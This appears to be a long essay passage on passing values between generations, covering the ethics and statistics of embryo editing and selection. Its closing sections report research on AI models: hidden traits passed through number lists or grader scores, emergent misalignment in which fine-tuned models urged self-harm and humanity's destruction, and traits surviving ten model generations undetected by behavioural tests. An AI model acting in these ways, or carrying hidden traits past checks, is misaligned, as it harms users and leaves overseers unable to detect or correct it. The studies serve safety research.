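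A girl whose parents edited a gene to make her musical can still argue with them about it, and she can refuse to play the cello. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked Habermas why it should matter morally whether her genes came from a designer or from her parents' choice of partner and nature. He replied that a designer has made a decision and has to answer for it. The girl can demand to know why her parents chose music when athletic ability would have been far more useful. Once the technique exists, even an unedited child can ask why her parents did nothing. This may be an argument for a ban, since parents who weren't allowed to edit would have no decision to explain.

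Early training is a harder case for Habermas. Parents may drill a future tennis champion before she is old enough to accept or refuse, and the effects may be permanent. He says that we can criticise such training on the same grounds as genetic editing, so it can't excuse editing. That is fair, but it means that the fault lies in shaping a child narrowly and irreversibly, whether by training or by editing. An edit that gave her a slightly better memory might then be less objectionable than years of tennis training. Habermas doubts that even a general advantage like memory is safe, because people who can't forget may suffer for it. But people with poor memories suffer too, and leaving memory to chance doesn't protect children from either problem.

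Michael Sandel draws a different conclusion from the comparison with upbringing. He thinks the resemblance between editing and ambitious parenting counts against both. In *The Case Against Perfection*, he rejects the argument that design violates the child's freedom, since no child chooses her own genes. He objects instead to the parents' attitude. For him, children are gifts, and part of being a parent is learning to love whoever arrives, which he calls "openness to the unbidden", a phrase from the theologian William May. May distinguished a love that accepts the child as she is from a love that tries to improve her. Parents need both, but Sandel fears that enhancement would let the second crowd out the first. He thinks intensive test preparation and too many lessons already do this.

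Whether choosing a child's genes makes parents less accepting is partly an empirical question, and some parents could surely choose a trait and still adore a child who lacked it. But if Sandel is right, genetic choice may change parents first. If people no longer knew how to welcome a child whose traits they hadn't chosen, society would have lost something important, even if its children were much like children today.

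### Last year's model

Lewis feared that one generation would dominate all the later ones. Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's child*, describes nearly the opposite, a world in which each generation of enhanced children soon falls behind the next. He observes that genetic enhancement will arrive in the next few decades only if the technology improves quickly. If it does, children enhanced in 2035 will have better enhancements than those enhanced in 2030, and children enhanced in 2040 will have better ones still. These edits work only on embryos, so people can't update them later as they could replace a phone or learn a new skill.

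Sparrow expects employers to prefer people with the newest enhancements, and parents to feel some disappointment, since by their own standards their child is already inferior to the neighbours' new baby. He admits this is speculation. His deeper claim is that a person whose genes can become obsolete has become a kind of product. People grow old, but only products become obsolete, because a product has a purpose that a later version can serve better. Calling a person's genes obsolete treats her as an early version of something. People with no enhancements would eventually be in the same position.

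The argument doesn't apply to therapy, because therapy aims at health, and a healthy person doesn't become less healthy when doctors invent a new treatment. As Sparrow says, the argument also depends heavily on how fast enhancements improve. In many countries people are taller than their grandparents were, thanks largely to better food and less disease, and nobody calls the grandparents obsolete. Sparrow could answer that nobody designed the grandchildren to be taller. Still, if improvements were gradual and modest, people would probably regard them much as they regard this increase in height.

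### Would she have existed otherwise?

A couple who foresee this might decide to wait. But if they conceive in 2035 instead of 2030, a different egg and sperm will produce a different child. The girl conceived in 2030 can't complain that her parents should have waited, because if they had, she would never have existed.

This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It also underlies Shiller's example of the energy policy that changes which children are born. Parfit explained it with two medical programmes, of which a government can afford only one. In the first, doctors test pregnant women for a condition that would disable the child, and cure it. In the second, doctors test women before they conceive for a different condition that would cause the same disability. Women who have it can avoid having a disabled child by waiting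 two months to conceive. Under either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born without the disability instead of with it.

If the government cancels the first programme, 1,000 children will have a disability that doctors could have cured. If it cancels the second, 1,000 children will also be disabled, but if their mothers had waited to conceive, different children would have been born instead. Cancelling the second programme therefore makes none of these children worse off, as long as their lives are worth living. Parfit still thought the two programmes were equally worthwhile. If he was right, the reason to prevent the disability can't depend on someone being worse off otherwise.

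Editing one embryo is like the first programme. If the musical girl's parents had a single embryo and the clinic edited it, the same girl could have lived without the edit. She can say that she would have been happier without it, and she may be right.

Selecting an embryo is like the second. Suppose the parents had five embryos and implanted the one with the highest polygenic score for musical ability. The girl can't say she would have been better off if they had ignored the scores, because they would probably have had one of her four potential siblings instead. Their choice led to her being born, but it didn't change any of her traits.

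Editing and selection can overlap in practice, since a clinic might edit several embryos and then choose among them. A large enough edit might also produce a different person. Habermas confined his argument to partial changes that leave the child's identity intact. Without that limit, we get the strange result that a child has less to complain of the more thoroughly her parents redesign her.

The New Atlantis' *Gene Editing* uses the same contrast to argue that editing out a disease is better than selecting against it, because editing treats a patient, whereas selection discards the patient and keeps a healthier one. This assumes that an early embryo is already a patient, which many people deny. Even for those who accept that assumption, editing has the drawback that a mistake could injure the child, a risk the selected child does not face.

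It may be possible to wrong people without making them worse off. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child to sell it into slavery. The child would not have existed without the sale, and its life is barely worth living, yet the couple have plainly wronged it. Habermas's complaint is similar. It concerns the girl's standing in relation to her parents, so it could hold even if the edit made her happier.

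The objection applies less well to selection. A selected child's genes were combined by chance, like everyone else's, and no one altered them to carry out an intention. Habermas objects to selection on other grounds, mainly that parents create embryos on condition that they pass a test, and that a rejected embryo can never confirm its consent. The child who passes may still dislike knowing that she exists because she met a standard, but she can't claim, as the edited girl can, that her parents are co-authors of her character.

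So a population could change a great deal through many generations of selection without anybody being worse off than they would otherwise have been. Anyone who objects to the result will need a reason that doesn't depend on there being a victim, such as the loss of something valuable.

### Who should choose for her?

An embryo can't consent to being edited, but as The New Atlantis points out, newborns can't consent to surgery either, and doctors operate on them when they need it. The test is whether the people who decide are acting for the child.

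Gregg (2021), in *Regulating genetic engineering guided by human dignity, not genetic essentialism*, proposes that the present generation hold in trust the dignity of people who don't yet exist. By dignity he means decisional autonomy, a person's ability to make her own decisions. He models the trust on the principle that adults must act in a child's best interests. International declarations often treat the human genome as having a moral status of its own, which editing would violate. Gregg rejects that view, partly because biologists find no fixed essence in a species. On his account, editing can resemble preventive medicine. Removing a gene for a fatal childhood disease protects the child's autonomy, because she has to be alive to make decisions. Citizens, advised by doctors and ethicists, would work out together what else the trust allows.

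A trustee has to manage the property for the beneficiary and not for himself, which would rule out editing a child to be obedient. The trust's implications are less clear for musical talent, which opens one career and may bring pressure to follow it. Habermas also saw a problem with deciding such questions by democratic vote. A majority that required parents to pursue goals beyond preventing agreed evils would interfere with their private lives, while one that merely permitted enhancement would still leave parents responsible for the choice they made. Gregg's trust therefore works best for serious disease, which is also his main concern.

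Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for the development of reproductive genetic technology, would leave much more to parents. He argues that either chance, the state, a committee of professionals or the parents must determine a child's genes. He favors parents because they usually care most about the particular child and, since they disagree with one another about what is good, won't all choose the same thing. His goal, which he calls genomic emancipation, is to free parents from needless restrictions and give them the tools to choose, so that their children will have healthier and more capable lives.

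He does accept limits. He thinks parents should have to tell children what they chose for them, and the law should forbid choices that would leave a child unable to speak for herself. Clinics should refuse some requests, such as one for an extremely obedient child. If children with a certain edit grow up and condemn it, society should probably stop other parents from choosing it. That last limit is also his answer to Habermas, since the edited girl regains some control by helping to decide what happens to the next generation. He argues against Lewis that power over descendants needn't weaken them, because parents can use it to make their children more capable of going their own way.

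The second reply is a good one. Parents who cure a child's deafness give her more choices, as do parents who teach her to read. The appeal to feedback is less convincing. The edited girl's testimony may spare other children, but it comes too late for her, and by the time she is 25 clinics may have treated thousands more. Feedback also faces Jonas's problem that makers can shape what their successors want. Benson-Tilsen's ban on silencing covers the extreme cases, but it would be harder to apply to an edit that made children slightly more agreeable.

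### Setting the values of an AI system

People who train AI systems also decide what those systems will favour and refuse. Lewis's argument about power applies most easily here, because the people under that power can be ordinary human beings. A few hundred employees of a company can influence what a very large number of users read and believe, whether or not the system has any experiences. But the company didn't make its users, who can disagree with the system or stop using it, and its control over what the system learns is far from perfect. One can still use Lewis's contrast between old teachers and Conditioners to ask whether a company that trains its system to be honest holds itself to the same standard.

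Habermas's argument fails at its first step when applied to AI. The edited girl can complain that her parents interfered with a beginning that nobody would otherwise have controlled. An untrained AI model is a set of more or less random numbers, so it would have had no freer character without its developers. If the system isn't a person, the developers also have nobody to wrong. If it were a person, its dependence would in one respect be worse than the girl's, because developers can retrain a system for as long as they run it, while her parents' power over her genes ended when she was an embryo.

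The non-identity problem partly applies to AI systems. A system that developers train from scratch could not have had other values and still been the same system, so it is in much the same position as the selected child. Retraining an existing system is more like editing, though it is harder to say whether the system is still the same one afterwards. Sparrow's worry hardly applies, because software already becomes obsolete. A developer would be reckless to follow Sandel's advice and welcome whatever values emerged from training. Parents can safely welcome whoever arrives because human babies are all fairly similar.

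Gregg's idea of a trust could apply to AI in two ways that conflict. A trustee for the girl would protect her ability to reject her parents' plans. If developers protected an AI system's ability to reject their plans, they would give up some of the power to correct it that later generations of people might need.

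## How far could genetic choice change a population?

The examples of the cellist, the descendants with no ear for music and the population engineered for obedience all depend on someone being able to choose a child's traits and get them. At present nobody can do that reliably. Parents who pick the best of a few embryos can expect to shift a trait such as intelligence by a few points, and very few parents do it. Editing many genes at once might shift traits much further, but no one can yet do it in embryos. The change in a population depends as much on how many families use a method as on how much it changes each child, so even a powerful method would leave humanity much as it is if only a few families used it.

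### What clinics can do now

In embryo selection, a doctor first gives the woman hormones so that several eggs ripen at once. About five days after fertilisation, the clinic takes cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA. Software then calculates each embryo's polygenic score, giving more weight to the variants that were most strongly associated with the trait in studies of many thousands of adults.

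Clinics have tested embryos for abnormal chromosomes and single-gene diseases for over two decades, according to the Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. Screening for complex traits became possible only once laboratories could read a whole genome accurately from very few cells and geneticists had useful scores for those traits. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, name the first child born after such screening as Aurea.

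Several companies now sell polygenic scores for embryos. Orchid offers scores for conditions including schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease and cancer, according to the blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. Genomic Prediction and Herasight also combine many risks into a single number, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Herasight calls its number a "polygenic longevity index" and says that most people gain one to four years of healthy life. When the blogger tried the index on twenty embryos, the healthiest had an estimated gain of 1.66 years.

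These figures are predictions, since no child chosen this way has grown old. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, describes polygenic screening as still experimental, with most of the data coming from models. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compared choosing real embryos by a breast cancer score with choosing them by the usual visual grading of embryo quality. The embryos picked by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in their ranking on the score. The researchers don't know whether that difference would affect a child's health.

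Heritable editing also requires IVF, because nobody can safely reach a naturally conceived embryo. A scientist puts the editing molecules into the fertilised egg, ideally before it divides, so that every cell of the future child carries the change. If the molecules act later, some cells carry the edit and others don't, which is called mosaicism. The molecules may also alter DNA in unintended places.

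Only one scientist is publicly known to have taken edited embryos to birth. In 2018 He Jiankui of Shenzhen announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, whose genomes he had edited in the hope of making them immune to HIV. He had worked outside China's regulations and, as Visscher and colleagues note, breached the requirement for informed consent. His work caused an international outcry, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

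Laboratory work has since moved on to base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In 2026 Dieter Egli and colleagues reported using it in human embryos to alter variants that affect disease risk. The work attracted attention because earlier attempts with CRISPR had often damaged chromosomes, according to the Hastings Center's *Off Target*, which also criticizes enthusiastic news coverage for making the technique look safer and more inevitable than the evidence supports. The company Nucleus Genomics had a role in the research, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* quotes the company's hope of being "a natural pathway" for bringing such technologies into clinics. The Center campaigns on these issues and doesn't share that hope. A few weeks later Nature published a study in which Kathy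 Niakan's group used base editing to disable a gene involved in embryo development, without trying to correct a disease.

Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that scientists were worried about edits to embryos at the single-cell stage. Smith and Hunt (2026) argue in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* against any heritable use of embryo editing for at least ten years, because they see little medical need for it and think its safety is unproven and the ethical questions are unresolved.

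### The expected gain from choosing an embryo

The benefit of embryo selection is easy to estimate. Suppose a couple has *n* embryos and implants the one with the highest score. Compared with an embryo picked at random, the child can expect a gain of

gain = σ × √(r²/2) × E(max of *n*).

Here σ is the trait's standard deviation, a measure of how widely people vary, and r² is the share of the trait's variance that the score explains. E(max of *n*) is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formula divides r² by two because siblings get their genes from the same two parents, so their scores have only half the variance found in the whole population.

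Take ten embryos, a score that explains 5% of the variance, and a trait measured like IQ, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average highest of ten draws is 1.54, so

gain = 1.54 × √(0.05/2) × 15 = 1.54 × 0.158 × 15 ≈ 3.65,

or about 3.7 points. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of embryos, and for a much better score.

| Embryos | Average highest draw | Gain if the score explains 5% | Gain if it explains 20% |
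| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 points | 11.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 points | 15.4 points |

Selecting from more embryos brings diminishing returns. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, and no clinic can produce a thousand. A typical IVF cycle yields about five viable embryos, and older women usually have fewer. Improving the genetic score used to rank the embryos helps more, although the score must explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

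Published estimates are close to these. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) simulated embryos by recombining the genomes of real adults. With a score that explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ, the gain was about 3 points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five. The formula gives 3.4 and 2.6. The *Science fictions* post puts the gain from ten at about 3.5 points with a score explaining 4.9%. *Embryo selection*, by the independent writer Gwern, estimates about 3 points with the best score available in 2016.

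They agree less about the maximum gain, which the *Science fictions* post puts at 6 points for ten embryos and Gwern puts at 9. The post assumes that a perfect score of the present type would explain 14% of the variance, an estimate from comparing siblings. Gwern assumes 33%, from comparing people in general. The sibling estimate is the better guide here, because a score can predict well among strangers partly by picking up differences in upbringing, which embryos of the same couple don't have.

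Polygenic scores have improved since 2019. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) cites scores that predict up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. A newer commercial score, whose developers haven't disclosed exactly how they built it, explains about 16% of the variance in a short reasoning test. It explains somewhat less between siblings, which would make the gain from choosing among ten embryos about 6 points. That figure may be too low, because short tests measure ability imperfectly and so make any polygenic score look less predictive than it is. Even so, choosing among ten embryos could not come close to a gain of 20 or 30 points.

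A couple can also predict little about their own child from an average gain. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families with grown children to see what would have happened if the parents had chosen an embryo by its genetic score for height. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 families, and was shorter than the siblings' average in 5. For IQ, the researchers assumed average parents, ten embryos and a score three times as good as the one they had. The chosen child would still have had about a one in four chance of an IQ below the population average.

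Companies that screen for disease can quote much more impressive figures. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, found that discarding only the riskiest embryos does little, but implanting the one with the lowest risk score can cut the relative risk of some diseases by nearly half. The *Science fictions* post argues that some of these reductions are illusory. If obesity means a body mass index above 40, choosing among ten embryos might reduce the number of cases by almost 45% while lowering the average index by about one point. Someone whose index drops from 41 to 40 no longer counts as obese but has nearly all the same health problems. The reduction would be real for cancer, which a person either has or doesn't have. Most of the traits that matter for constitutive risk, such as shyness or kindness,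 vary by degree, as weight does.

### From one family to a population

If 1% of the children in a generation gained 3.65 points each, the average of the whole generation would rise by 0.01 × 3.65, or about 0.04 points. No survey could detect so small a change. The number of geniuses would also barely rise. About 1,350 people in a million now score above 145 on a scale of this kind, and that would increase to about 1,366.

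Inheritance preserves such a gain but doesn't increase it. The chosen children pass on their variants, but when they have children with people whose parents didn't select, more descendants each inherit a smaller share of the advantage. If 1% of parents selected in every generation, and nothing counteracted the effect, raising the average by one standard deviation would take about 410 generations, or 10,000 years.

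If everybody selected, however, the average would rise by 3.65 points in one generation and by nearly a standard deviation in four, or about a century. This assumes that the score keeps working equally well, which is doubtful, since each round of selection uses up some of the variation that the score measures. Karavani and colleagues left selection on that scale to future studies, but their formulas show that a couple who give equal weight to four unrelated traits would gain half as much in each as they would by selecting for that trait alone, so 3.65 points becomes about 1.8.

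### Editing many variants at once

Editing could have much larger effects because it isn't limited to the variants that the parents carry. Visscher and colleagues modelled these effects for five common diseases. For each disease, they took ten variants that large studies had linked to it, chosen for effect size and for how common the harmful version is. They assumed that each variant itself causes part of the risk, that the effects add up, and that a clinic could replace every harmful version with the protective one. They then calculated the lifetime risk of each disease for a person with these edits and an otherwise average genome.

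| Disease | Risk without editing | Risk after ten edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

The effects on some measurements were even larger. Five edits lowered LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations, to a level far below what almost anybody has naturally. The effects were this large because some strongly protective variants are rare. Nearly everyone carries two copies of the less healthy version and would benefit from an edit.

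The results for mental illness are more modest. Geneticists usually assume that people fall ill when an underlying liability, made up of many small influences, crosses a threshold. On that model, cutting the risk of depression from 15% to 9% means lowering liability by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the equivalent figure for schizophrenia is about 0.8. By comparison, choosing the best of ten embryos with the 5% score shifts IQ by 0.24 standard deviations. Ten edits might therefore do only slightly more for some mental traits than selection could, though in principle editors could make more than ten.

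Visscher and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of genetic variants could become technically possible within about 30 years. They mention height and intelligence as conceivable targets, and expect that such editing could produce people unlike any who have ever lived. They also come close to describing constitutive risk when they write that radically different future populations "may develop very different values from those living today".

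*Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply to their paper in the same issue of Nature, argues that the technology carries considerable risk for uncertain benefits. The New World explains one reason for doubt. Approved gene-editing treatments, such as Casgevy for sickle-cell disease, treat single-gene conditions and alter a patient's blood cells, not an embryo. But most common diseases involve many genes, and a treatment might have to be different for each person.

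Visscher and colleagues concede much of this. Studies usually find a stretch of DNA associated with a disease, and the true cause may be a neighbouring variant. If the two most important variants for coronary artery disease turned out not to cause it, the predicted reduction would fall from 32-fold to less than 10-fold. A variant that protects against one disease may also increase the risk of another, and its effect may change with the environment or the rest of the genome. Cheaper ways of editing adults' cells might also make editing embryos unnecessary, and adults can consent. The table therefore shows what would happen if everything worked as the statistics suggest, which makes it a poor forecast, though it is useful for deciding whether to worry.

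A powerful edit that few people used would do little to a population's average, but it could greatly change the extremes. If 1% of people had the five-standard-deviation reduction in cholesterol, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. No one has shown that such a large edit is possible for any mental trait, but suppose, for illustration, that one could raise an IQ-like trait by five standard deviations. If 1% of people had it, the average would rise by less than one point. The number scoring above 145 would rise from about 1,350 to about 11,100 per million, and nearly nine in ten of those high scorers would be people whose parents had chosen the edit.

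Partial uptake would also make the risk of disease more unequal. Visscher and colleagues calculated that this inequality would rise at first as editing became more common, and would fall below its present level only when more than half of the population had edited genomes.

### Would edited people become a new species?

Stephen Hawking feared that superhumans would leave unimproved people to die out or become unimportant. Kornienko thinks a separate species of such people is very unlikely. One of her arguments is about numbers. Any two people differ at about 3 million of the roughly 3 billion base pairs, or letters, in their genomes. A modern human and a Neanderthal differ at about three times as many. She relaxes that standard and supposes that 6 million differences would be enough for a new species. Genetic enhancement would still come nowhere near it. (Ten edits, or even several hundred,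 are a tiny number beside 3 million.)

Kornienko admits that the number of differences matters less than reproductive isolation, in which something keeps two groups from having children together. This can happen quickly in nature. On the Galapagos, finches from one island bred with those from another, and their offspring had such large beaks that the local birds ignored them. Within two generations they were breeding only among themselves. Kornienko finds it hard to imagine that enhanced humans would never marry anyone else. A geneticist could deliberately make the two groups infertile with each other, for instance by altering the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other, but this would do nothing for the child and hardly any parents would ask for it. Parents would also choose different enhancements, so their children wouldn't form one distinct type. She concludes that a new species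 would require a totalitarian state with complete control over reproduction.

Kornienko is probably right about the species, but this settles little about constitutive risk. A population can lose its capacity for grief and still be able to have children with people who grieve. Such a loss doesn't need millions of edits either. In Kornienko's own example, an editor could reproduce a rare condition that covers the whole face in hair, which depends on very few genes in the cases that scientists understand. If most parents chose it, people could no longer read one another's expressions easily, and she allows that this might count as a change in human nature.

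In her view, we are protected because most parents would not choose it. Daniels also required a change to be widespread, and editing can become widespread only if most people give up natural conception for IVF. Kornienko thinks they would do so only if the procedure became very cheap and simple and the social pressure became very strong, or if a government forced them. Even a dictator who wanted enhanced soldiers would have to wait 20 years for them to grow up.

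This argument is strong for the next few decades but less convincing for the next few centuries. Parents who saw their neighbours' children doing better might make the same genetic choices without a dictator persuading them. Governments could feel similar competitive pressure. Visscher and colleagues suggest that countries might permit embryo editing to raise intelligence for fear that rivals would outcompete them. They cite a survey in which 64% of Indians supported such editing, a far higher share than in any other country surveyed.

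People might also behave as if there were two human species when there was only one. Kornienko points out that racists have never needed genetic evidence to treat others as a different kind of being, and that the public might idealise edited people or discriminate against them. A biologist would still class two groups as one species if they could have children together but thought it shameful. Yet the groups might come to live such different lives that neither recognised its own values in the other.

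### Changes that nobody chose

Parents might change a population in ways that none of them wanted. Benson-Tilsen wants parents to have these choices, but he has also compiled a long list of what could go wrong, *Downside risks of genomic selection*, under the name tsvibt. He says that some of these risks are unlikely or fixable, and that the benefits may outweigh them.

A score is only a stand-in for a trait, and it may stop working when someone pushes it far beyond the people in whom researchers tested it, as exam results stop measuring knowledge once teachers drill pupils only in how to pass. Benson-Tilsen illustrates the danger with Robert Wadlow, who grew to almost nine feet, had trouble with his circulation and died at 22. Wadlow had a hormonal disorder, but a genome designed for extreme height might cause similar problems. Any fifty variants for tallness may be harmless together, while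 a thousand might produce a body too large for the heart to supply. Researchers couldn't see this in advance, because no living person has all thousand. They also study only people who were born, so they would miss combinations that kill an embryo.

Choosing among ten embryos hardly raises this problem, since the couple might have conceived the selected embryo anyway. The problem becomes serious with large numbers of edits, or with selection that continues for many generations.

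Side effects can appear much sooner, because most variants affect more than one trait. The *Science fictions* post estimates that parents who chose among ten embryos for educational success would raise their child's risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4 times. The post also reports that variants linked to higher IQ tend to go with slightly lower agreeableness and with lower conscientiousness. The genetic correlations are −0.10 and −0.25, where −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions.

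Such correlations have a small effect on one child. If IQ and conscientiousness are equally heritable, a gain of 0.24 standard deviations in IQ brings a loss of 0.25 × 0.24, or 0.06, in conscientiousness, which is too small for a parent to notice. But if everyone selected in the same way for ten generations, and the correlation held, the loss would reach 0.6 standard deviations. The average person would then be less conscientious than about 73% of people today.

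The evidence for these side effects is mixed. Among several thousand American children, those with higher values on the newer commercial score had fewer attention problems and did not have more autistic traits. These comparisons were between children from different families, so upbringing may explain part of the result. The *Science fictions* post also acknowledges that genetic correlations may be weaker within families, which would make the unwanted effects smaller.

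Animal and plant breeders have more experience of the unintended effects of selection. Karavani and colleagues mention the health problems of dairy cattle and broiler chickens bred for production and growth, and a flavour variant that tomato breeders lost. The breeders didn't intend to reduce flavour, but they were selecting for other traits.

Selection could reduce kindness in the same way. If researchers can measure conscientiousness, companies can add it to the score and accept a smaller gain in IQ. They can't do this for a trait unless researchers have measured it in hundreds of thousands of people, and kindness is much harder to measure than height or years of schooling. A love of music may be just as hard to protect. The example of descendants who lost it as a side effect of selection for calmness is therefore not absurd, although no one has evidence that calmness and indifference to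 music share any genes. Benson-Tilsen adds that large studies tend to miss unusual people, whose gifts may depend on rare combinations of variants. If each of those variants looks slightly bad by itself, selection will tend to remove it.

Parents would have to make similar choices for these changes to affect a population rather than scattered families. Kornienko expects some parents to want musical children and others to want athletes, or to prefer kindness to ambition. But parents who disagree about what makes a good life may still rely on the same company's index. When Genomic Prediction or Herasight gives an embryo a single overall score, its staff have already decided how much a year of life or a case of depression should count. A few people could therefore influence the direction of change across many families without those families intending it.

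Benson-Tilsen cites the Holstein cow as a warning of what can happen when breeders agree. There are many millions of Holsteins, but they have about as much genetic variety as a randomly mating herd of fewer than 100. Humans are far from that. Visscher and colleagues think fears of lost diversity are mostly unfounded, because tens of thousands of places in the genome affect the traits being edited, and editing would change only a few of them.

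If every couple in the world chose the best of ten embryos using a polygenic score that explains 5% of the variance in IQ, that variance would fall by less than 2% in the first generation, by the selection formula. People would differ from one another almost as much as they do now. But average IQ would rise slightly, and traits that nobody was measuring might shift with it.

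## How can AI change the values that are passed on?

Genetic selection needs many generations and the cooperation of millions of couples. AI could change the values that are passed on without changing anyone's DNA, and this could happen in two ways. If AI systems inherit the world from humans, their values will be the ones that matter, and those may shift from one model to the next. If people still inherit it, their values may shift because they grow up talking, writing and working with AI. Researchers know more about shifts between models, because they can run ten generations of small models in a laboratory, whereas two recent experiments on people followed participants for only about two weeks after they had talked to a chatbot.

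### How one model shapes the next

A new model rarely learns from human writing alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude uses a document describing its intended character to write practice conversations and rank possible answers. The company can then train future versions of Claude on these conversations and rankings.

An older AI model can influence a new one by writing examples for it to imitate or by grading its answers. A grader only scores what the new model has written, so it can steer the new model without giving it any text to copy.

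Training new language models on the output of old ones doesn't have to do harm. Gwern argues in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that the practice is common and provides a lot of extra data. If the older model gives honest answers and is good at arithmetic, the newer one may pick up both traits. It may also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on and nobody can find in the data.

Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that one model can pass a preference to another through data that doesn't mention it, and named this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers give a "teacher" model a standing instruction, for example to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers. Then they fine-tune a "student" on the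 remaining answers, which means they train an existing model further on a small set of examples. The student never sees the instruction about cats, yet it names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

In the repeat, each student trained on 10,000 number lists and then answered each of 50 questions 100 times. With the model's usual standing instruction in place, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

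Teacher and student start as copies of the same model, which matters because the numbers are not a code that any reader could decipher. Cloud and colleagues proved that if such a student takes a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data at all, it cannot end up further from the teacher on the measure used to train the teacher. Learning to write the teacher's numbers can therefore pull the student towards the teacher's taste in animals.

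The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The effect weakened if the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also mostly disappeared if the student's standing instruction differed between training and testing. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether those results also depended on LoRA.

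Traits pass much less easily between different models. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the effect does not appear when teacher and student come from different base models, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found it substantially weaker across models than within one. But traits can pass through ordinary prose, not just numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up traits from faithful paraphrases of unrelated text despite heavy filtering, though only two of the five traits transferred strongly.

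Hidden traits can also pass through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a small student model wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge model with an implanted preference for one animal scored them. The student learned only from its own lists and the scores, but in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment its preference moved towards the judge's animal. The shifts were tiny. Kim and Choi give the example of one that changes the likelihood of one animal's name relative to another's by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. To avoid passing on hidden traits, a company might therefore use a judge unrelated to the model it is training.

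### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned on computer code with security holes, gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and advocated wiping out humanity. Models that Betley's group trained on secure code did not behave like this. The group called the effect emergent misalignment.

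In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated earlier work on training models on insecure code, using GPT-4o and twelve open models. They report that misaligned behaviour had appeared in about 20% of answers to eight questions that the original researchers picked for showing interesting behaviour, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, a model had to finish a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, the model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, the same model described hunting the person down with a gun.

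Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of the twelve open models, both very large. It also appeared late in training, so they could avoid it entirely by stopping early, while keeping an average of 93% of the coding skill being taught. This is reassuring for a developer who knows what to look for, but the effect was stronger in larger models, which companies are most likely to put in charge of something.

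Testing for such changes is harder than it looks from the percentages. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including flattery, deception and hostility to people. Models with nearly the same overall score could have very different mixes of these behaviours. A company that compared only the overall scores of successive generations might see no change while its models shifted from flattery to hostility.

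### Ten generations of owls

Value drift requires more than one step. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the number experiment to ten generations. They trained three copies of a small open model until every answer about animals mentioned an owl. Each copy then wrote lists of numbers, a filter removed everything except the numbers, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. Each new model then wrote the numbers used to train the next.

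Owls appeared in 55.6% of answers after the first step and in 21.1% by the tenth generation. The original model mentioned no owls in 300 answers. After the large initial drop, each step kept about 90% of the trait on average.

Vo and colleagues also removed the standing instruction that the models had been trained with. The tenth-generation models then never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as their first teachers'. When the researchers added that shift to the untouched original model, it began to mention owls. So a trait can survive in a line of models even when a test of their behaviour doesn't detect it.

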